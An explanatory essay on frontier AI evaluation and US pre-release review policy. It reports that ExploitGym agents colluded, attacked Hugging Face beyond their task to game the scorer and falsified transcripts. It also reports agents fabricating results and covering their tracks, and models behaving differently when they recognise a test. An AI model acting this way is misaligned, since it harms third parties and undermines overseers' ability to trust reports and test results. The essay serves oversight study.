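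A dangerous-capability test measures how much a model could help someone who wants to cause harm. Testers give the model tools, and they may use a version that its developer has not trained to refuse, because a refusal would hide the ability. They also let the model try each task many times. A model that solves a hacking task 5% of the time will usually look harmless to a tester who tries once, but an attacker who runs it 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

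Other tests examine a model's safeguards and behaviour. Testers try to get the public version to help with harmful requests, as NIST did with DeepSeek's models. They also give a model an ordinary goal and an opportunity to cheat or deceive, then read the transcript to see what it does.

Companies decide how much access outsiders get. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and extensive unpublished information. The Decoder says the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by fabricating results or covering their tracks. The incidents show that the problem is not confined to one company, though their number doesn't measure how common it is.

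Testers often have little time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, whereas earlier testers had months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Automation helps with tests that software can score, but it helps less with judging whether a strange transcript shows deception or confusion.

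### A hacking test that reached a real company

In ExploitGym, a capability test that OpenAI ran in July 2026, each AI agent gets a piece of software with a known vulnerability, running on a separate machine. The agent has to exploit the vulnerability to retrieve a "flag", an arbitrary piece of data that proves it broke in. A program scores the result. The flag is easy to check, but it doesn't show how the agent got it. The designers also included some vulnerabilities that nobody could exploit in the intended way, which made those tasks impossible.

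OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents based on several models and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had impossible tasks and looked for a general way to fool the scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scorer worked, even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

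The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that appeared in most of the transcripts. OpenAI describes the unreleased model as an internal prototype that it did not intend to release. Its technical report also records earlier warnings from May, when agents communicated in unexpected ways, and from early July, when they compromised an internal system and caused an outage.

Testing the agents one at a time would have missed part of the danger. METR found that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

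### The inquiry into the breach

Three outside researchers investigated, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, on three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had agreed with the company to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was the company already using them internally?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
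3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The agreement excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate. A regulator would most want answers to these questions before letting a similar model go on sale.

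The researchers read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They could not query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. The researchers studying the transcripts therefore couldn't use the paired-input method, which would have meant rerunning the test with one thing changed, for example by replacing the impossible tasks with solvable ones. This would have been the most direct way to answer the seventh question.

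More time and data led METR to revise its report substantially after each return visit. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, for which it supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit it supplied 1,196, some of which were also in the first set, chosen by searching for contact with the main message board. METR traced 100 random messages to their authors and concluded that the agents in its final collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

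Three people could not read that much text, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. OpenAI gave them computing credits for this, which METR values at about $400,000, but they took no payment. METR warns that the AI assistants were often unreliable and that some of their mistakes probably remain. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts.

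The evidence was not fully reliable, because agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The falsifications METR found were small and mostly experimental, but it could not rule out subtler ones. This matters because auditors normally treat such logs as a record of what a system did.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the scope and general terms of the inquiry. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting decisions. It stands by its findings, but investigators who depend on invitations have a reason to be lenient even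 if they are unpaid.

No law required OpenAI to issue that invitation. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach did not even trigger California's duty to report "critical safety incidents", which the state defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect the official test, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training data include many descriptions of them. Test scenarios also tend to be tidier and more dramatic than real work, which can make them easier to recognise.

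Researchers measure test awareness in several ways, the simplest of which is to ask the model. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. People scored 0.92. A model that can answer the question may not consider it when nobody asks.

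Evaluators count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did so in about 13% of transcripts from its automated audits. Apollo Research found a rate of 58% in its own scenarios, compared with 22% for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.1. Because the rate for the same model depends so heavily on the scenarios, comparisons between models are useful only when the tests are the same.

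These counts miss any suspicion that a model does not write down. Anthropic's researchers looked for it by finding patterns in Sonnet 4.5's internal activity associated with recognising a test, then suppressing them. Misbehaviour increased in some of the tests. OpenAI and Apollo studied the same question using the written reasoning of OpenAI's models, and found that covert rule-breaking became less common when the reasoning mentioned an evaluation and more common when it did not. Both groups changed the models' awareness of being tested and saw behaviour change, which is much stronger evidence that awareness affects behaviour than a correlation would be.

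A model's ability to recognise tests can have a large effect on the results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will misbehave in only 0.1% of test cases (0.02 × 0.05). A tester who runs 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. In that case, the tester would conclude from the 3/n rule that the true rate is below 0.3%, although it is actually 2%.

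By 2026, models' ability to recognise tests was disrupting evaluations. In its February report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that Apollo ran preliminary tests but did not give a formal assessment, because the model had mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought the results would reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere. The International AI Safety Report, published the same month, also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

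Developers and evaluators have tried to make tests more realistic, for example by having a new model continue real conversations that users had with an older one, with identifying details removed. This works less well for agents, because a realistic test of whether an agent would misuse a company's systems requires a convincing imitation of the company. Developers can also monitor models after release, when the tasks are real, but some harm may occur before anyone notices. Training a model to stop mentioning tests would lower the measured rate of test awareness, but the model might still recognize when it is being tested.

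The ExploitGym agents recognised that they were being scored and tried to cheat. Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse, depending on what it has learned to gain from the test.

### The American access framework

The US government's interest grew after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order dated 2 June, President Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a review with these parts:

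- The director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
- A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
- The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
- The government and the developer choose partners for early access together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

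The government's 30 days come before the partners get the model, and public release usually comes later. The total delay can therefore exceed a month, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. An earlier proposal would have given the government 90 days. The order says that none of this authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model.

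Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had built Fable 5, the public model, on Mythos 5, a stronger cybersecurity system. The government was concerned that users could bypass the safeguards. In response, Anthropic switched off both models worldwide. Fortune (2026) reports that on 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but kept the restrictions on Fable 5.

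On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners at the government's request, although it had planned an open launch. According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not think this kind of access process should become the long-term default. The government approved a broad launch on 8 July, the day the first ExploitGym agents began using the main message board. GPT-5.6 Sol agents were among those that later used it. The agents were running in a test environment and not in the product the public received, so this doesn't prove that the approval was a mistake. But reviewing a model's capabilities does not establish what many copies of it will do together.

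Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, 19 days after their withdrawal. The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* adds that Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards.

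Officials finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. People briefed on it told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models, whose parameters anyone can download. This exclusion is odd because a developer can switch off a closed model but cannot recall downloaded copies of an open one.

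Models that a company uses only internally are another gap. The America First Policy Institute calls these undisclosed models a loophole, since the strongest systems are often unknown to the public. A developer may ask the government to assess a model in development, but the 30-day review is tied to a planned release, and the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no release date.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

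The government says companies take part by choice, and a White House official repeated in August that the framework was voluntary, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Commerce spokesman Benno Kass defended the department's handling of the Anthropic models as protecting both security and American leadership in AI. When the department lifted its export controls on the models, it cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that a product reaches people it should not, Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. On this view, the controls responded to one security problem and were not part of the voluntary review.

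Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, disputes this. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and asks which models it covers, who has seen the rules, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's institute, which needs access to models before release to do its work.

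Conner sets out the argument more fully in the Center for American Progress paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step created a licence, but together the steps gave the administration control over the standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public gets access. After Anthropic's experience, OpenAI could hardly treat a request from the same government as optional. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he worries that a president could use the same secret process to favour a political party or a company in which his family had invested.

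The company behind GPT-5.6 held the model back at the government's request and launched it widely once the government agreed, which can fairly be called "licensing in practice". The Anthropic case is closer to a product recall, because the models were already on sale. Neither company had a deadline, published criteria or a clear way to appeal, all of which applicants for a normal licence usually get. Other developers will have noticed both cases, but two cases from one summer don't show how the government will treat every later model.

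The legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a permit system that no statute authorized, and that the June order cited no statute. Export controls gave the Commerce Department another legal route, although Congress did not design them to decide when Americans may use a chatbot.

Critics disagree about what went wrong. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that models with similar hacking abilities faced only the voluntary review, and that the controls kept defenders from using the best tools to find flaws. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff for an "almost vibes-based system". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was less concerned about the model than about punishing Anthropic, with which it had been feuding over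 military uses of the company's AI. Outsiders cannot test this claim while the government keeps its reasons secret.

A developer that knew the hacking tests in advance, as Volkswagen knew the emissions test, could train a model to do badly on them. This is a good reason to classify the questions, but a much weaker reason to hide which models the rules cover or how a company can challenge a decision. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, while smaller developers cannot plan for a threshold they have never seen. A coalition of groups from left and right has asked for the framework to be published, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the largest companies gain from the secrecy.

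### Proposals for independent assessors

Many critics want more oversight. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the June order had the right structure but should have been mandatory. The 2026 proposals differ mainly on who should test the models and who should be able to stop a release.

OpenAI wants to strengthen CAISI as the government's main evaluator. Its plan, summarised by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), would also write recent state AI laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own. A government centre can handle classified tests and doesn't need a company's fees. But it is part of the administration, and the events of June made people on both sides doubt that an administration would keep politics out of its decisions.

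In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose using private auditors under government oversight. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so Congress should not depend on them to do the testing directly. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit.

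The assignment rule is the most valuable part. Suppose a borderline model has a 30% chance of passing any one auditor's test. A company that privately commissioned five independent audits and published the best would have an 83% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.7⁵). If the clearinghouse chose one auditor, the chance would stay at 30%. The company could still keep a bad result private, as some New York employers have done with audits of hiring tools, unless it were required to publish or report the result.

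Voluntary fees are a weakness, because the companies most in need of an audit can stay out. More of them would join if state or federal law required an audit and accepted one from the clearinghouse. Another objection is that nobody yet knows what a good audit consists of. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment in principle but warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that experts disagree about the main risks. Accreditation could therefore give official standing to poor tests. The best reply is that auditors could start with claims that are easier to check, such as whether a company ran the tests it described and whether outsiders can reproduce the results.

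Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in June, writing that government should be able to block a model if third-party assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein, a law professor, quotes this proposal and contrasts it with the export-control letter Anthropic received, which he says had no standards. Under Amodei's proposal, the assessor would be separate from the official who blocks the release, so a court would at least have a technical finding to examine.

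The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to any review before release. A government that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, and might move from safety conditions to demands about what a model may say. China's registration test includes political content, so the fear is realistic. To address this, Conner would let the executive restrict a model only temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, would build free-speech protections into any licensing system, although it is unclear whether a model's parameters count as speech.

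Competition with China is an argument both for and against pre-release review. RANE warns that restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. War on the Rocks shares the concern but concludes that the country needs a standing review body, because unpredictable pauses are more likely than known rules to drive customers away. That seems right for large customers, who can plan around a fixed delay. It is less clear for developers, who would lose a month or more on every major model even if the review never found a problem.

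### What an approval covers

A frontier model's name does not reliably indicate what evaluators have approved. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying system but had different safeguards and users. The government's partial clearance in June let selected defenders use the more dangerous product while the public version stayed off the market. The government had approved a use by particular people, much as the FDA authorises a device for an intended use.

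Safeguards can change faster than auditors can review them. Fable 5 came back after 19 days with stronger protections, so any earlier test of how easily users could get round its safeguards was out of date. An approval of the new version would also become outdated if Anthropic relaxed a filter that was blocking legitimate work. A model's abilities can change even if its parameters stay the same, because a developer may connect it to new tools, let it work for longer or run many copies together. The Hugging Face attack shows how much running many copies together can matter.

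Repeating a 30-day review for every change is impractical when companies release major models only months apart and adjust the surrounding software more often. Regulators could borrow the FDA's change control plans. A developer might agree in advance that it can add filters freely but must rerun set tests before connecting the model to new tools, and must return to the government after further training that improves the model's hacking ability. Outside evaluators could repeat a sample of the developer's tests.

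The comparison with medical devices has limits, because a frontier model may recognise a repeated test and behave differently, whereas a program that reads lung scans works the same way in a test as in use. Nobody has a complete list of the harms to test for, either. The American framework's thresholds are also classified, so a developer that has not been told them cannot work out whether an update has crossed one, and a customer cannot find out which version the government saw.
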